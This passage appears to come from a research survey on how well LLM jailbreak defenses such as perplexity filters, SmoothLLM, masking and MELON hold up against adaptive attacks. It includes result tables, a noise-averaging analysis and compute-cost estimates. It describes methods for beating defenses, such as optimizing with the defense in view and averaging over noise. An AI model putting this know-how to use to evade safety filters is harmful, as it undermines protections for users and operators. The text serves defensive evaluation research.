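The first experiment tested how much the attack's design mattered, using Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter. With 100 search steps, the attack succeeded on 88 percent of requests. The rate fell to 8 percent when the attack ignored the filter during optimization, and to 9.3 percent when there was a small technical mismatch between the search and the final test. With up to 500 steps, the full attack averaged 99.3 percent across three runs, two of which broke all 50 requests. A tester who ignored the filter would have reported 92 percent robustness, although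 the system's worst-case robustness on these requests was zero.

The next table shows the share of requests that Vicuna-7B refused. In the first and third columns of results, the attacker knew the model but not the defense. ICA is an older attack that uses manually written text instead of an optimized suffix.

| Defense | I²-GCG, defense unknown | I²-GCG, defense known | ICA, defense unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
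| None | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% | 0% | 66% |
| ICD | 96% | 0% | 82% |
| Self-reminder | 86% | 0% | 50% |
| PAT | 86% | 0% | 82% |
| Random replacement | 92% | 82% | 16% |
| Masking | 86% | 86% | 30% |

The first four defenses are deterministic, meaning they treat the same prompt the same way every time. ICD, Self-reminder and PAT add protective text to the prompt. All four looked strong until the attacker took them into account, which reduced their robustness to between 0 and 2 percent on the three models tested.

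The last two defenses randomly replace or mask about a quarter of the tokens, and a second model then repairs the text. These two defenses and SmoothLLM's character noise kept between 62 and 88 percent robustness against the attack designed for them. In this setup the model answers only one altered copy of the prompt, so the figures for SmoothLLM don't include its majority vote.

Chen and colleagues call the second set of figures loose, meaning that the true worst-case robustness is probably far lower. The certificates can't show how much lower, because at this noise level masking certifies at most seven changed tokens, even with a perfect detector. The lower limit for a 20-token suffix is therefore zero, and R for masking on Vicuna could be anything from 0 to 86 percent.

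The main argument for a low value is that some suffixes, such as an instruction to refuse the request, make a harmful request harmless, so a good safety detector can't be robust to every suffix. But the experiment measured whether a chat model refused, and a suffix that asks for a refusal doesn't produce a harmful answer. The argument therefore makes low robustness plausible for detectors but doesn't establish it for chat models.

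The ICA results are more direct evidence. Random replacement kept 82 percent robustness against the optimized suffixes but only 16 percent against ICA, which was not adapted to the defense. Vicuna with no defense did better against ICA. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repair step may have rephrased the requests so that the harm was less obvious. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, which looks for refusals and can count a harmless answer as a failure.

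ICA isn't restricted to a 20-token suffix, so its results don't lower the upper limit on robustness to suffix attacks. But a jailbreaker can send any prompt, and against unrestricted prompts, Vicuna's robustness with random replacement is at most 16 percent by this scoring.

### How noise hides a working prompt

When a defense adds fresh noise to every query, an attacker's search can't compare prompts reliably, because the noise can make a good suffix score worse than a poor one.

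Suppose two suffixes differ in their true average score by g, and the noise makes each measured score vary with standard deviation s. If the attacker averages n queries for each suffix and the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of choosing the better one is

Φ(g√n / (s√2)).

When g is one tenth of s, an attacker who compares two suffixes using one query each picks the better one 53 percent of the time. With 100 queries per suffix the probability is 76 percent, and with 1,000 it is 99 percent. A search that uses one query per suffix may therefore make almost no progress, even if some suffixes survive the noise and nearly always work.

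Researchers studying image classifiers had encountered this problem years earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that deprive an attacker of useful gradients, for example by including a step that has no gradient or by adding randomness. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail, and the classifier appears robust although the adversarial images still exist. Against random defenses, an attacker can optimize the attack's average result over many draws of the noise.

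For a smoothed model, averaging over noise draws estimates μ(x), the noise error rate that the attacker wants to raise. It also helps a tester interpret a failed attack. If success keeps rising as the attacker averages over more draws, the noise was preventing the search from finding prompts that work. If success levels off at a low rate, such prompts may be rare, or the search may be weak for some other reason.

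### SmoothLLM's adaptive tests

Robey and colleagues call adaptive attacks the gold standard and tried to build one against SmoothLLM. They proved that SmoothLLM has no gradient, because it samples random copies and takes a yes-or-no vote, and concluded that GCG can't attack it adaptively. That conclusion covers only one search method and doesn't show whether harmful prompts survive the noise. Neither the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues nor I²-GCG needs gradients.

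Robey and colleagues next considered averaging GCG's objective over several noisy copies of the prompt. Character noise changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and their gradients didn't line up. They therefore built a substitute for SmoothLLM that adds noise to tokens instead of characters, optimized suffixes on the average over its noisy copies, and tested those suffixes against the real SmoothLLM. With ten copies in the vote, they succeeded no more often than suffixes GCG had optimized against an undefended model.

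This was a reasonable attempt for its time, but it gives only a weak upper limit on robustness. The substitute altered only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. A suffix optimized to withstand random token changes may not withstand random character changes. The attack also had GCG's weaknesses as a search method.

An attacker can avoid the noisy search by starting with fluent text. PAIR's existing prompts and the published jailbreaks in the audit by Pratap and colleagues got past SmoothLLM on some models this way.

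Pratap and colleagues attribute their results to α, the per-copy blocking probability, being close to zero. That can't be true of all the prompts, because SmoothLLM would then have let almost all of them through. They also say, more accurately, that the noise leaves the attack intact, so the vote reproduces what the model would have done anyway. For prompts that the model already refuses, α is close to 1.

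*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) presents another attack against which SmoothLLM was "largely ineffective". The attack uses one model to generate jailbreak prompts and transfers them to others that the attacker can only query. The strongest defense in the paper's comparison edits the model's parameters, but the attack's success rates remained high even against it.

These results narrow the gap for an attacker who can send any text. They don't show how many short suffixes of odd characters still work after the noise is added, so SmoothLLM may still be hard to break with such suffixes alone.

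### Expensive searches as protection

If noise forces an attacker to do more computing, the defender gains something even if harmful prompts still exist. All practical cryptography depends on this kind of protection. Anyone could find an encryption key by trying every possibility, but there are far too many to try. Nasr and colleagues accept that requiring a lot of computing can be a legitimate defense, but they object to treating a few days of it as comparable. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) can break in 24 hours does not provide cryptographic security.

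The attacker's work grows much faster with the length of an encryption key than with the need to average over noise. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys while adding almost no work for the defender, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. With noise, the attacker needs only four times as many queries to tell apart two suffixes whose scores are half as far apart.

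According to Robey and colleagues, a standard GCG run takes about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU. If noise forced the attacker to repeat every query 1,000 times, the run would take about 62 days on one GPU, or 15 hours on 100 of them. That would discourage a casual user but not a well-funded group. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration. The real factor could be much larger for prompts with very similar scores, but unlike in cryptography, no argument shows that it must be.

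With the defenses in the AgentDojo tests, the search often needed only a few more queries. It typically took 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 20 with MELON. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110.

MELON had a larger effect on human attackers. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1 percent without MELON to 0.4 percent (one in 250) with it. These rates are hard to compare exactly because the prizes encouraged participants to keep submitting shorter versions of prompts that already worked. Still, needing hundreds of attempts would hinder attackers if the service suspended accounts after failed attacks, though it would matter less to those who can develop their prompts on another model.

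The measured effort an attack requires also depends on the best search method available, and new methods can reduce it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack that adjusts its effort to the difficulty of each request. The paper reports success on all 100 AdvBench requests in its test set for each of 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On average, the attack needed about 137 iterations and a suffix of 7.34 tokens. On four of the models, the best earlier gradient attacks averaged 53.2 percent success.

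The perfect score may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the test scores answers on much the same qualities that the attack uses to choose its targets. Even so, the suffixes are about a third as long as GCG's usual 20 tokens, and only slightly longer than the six or so tokens that Chen and colleagues certified for a smoothed detector. Earlier attacks needed longer suffixes and failed more often on the same models, so their failures were partly due to the search methods of the time.

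Defenses that fail against optimized attacks can still be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks, and Chen and colleagues note that real attackers usually know less than the white-box attacker in their tests. A company that wants to stop people from pasting in old jailbreaks can reasonably rely on tests with old jailbreaks. If it also needs to stop attackers who study the defense, it has to test against people and programs that do the same, and the result will still be only an upper limit on the defense's robustness.
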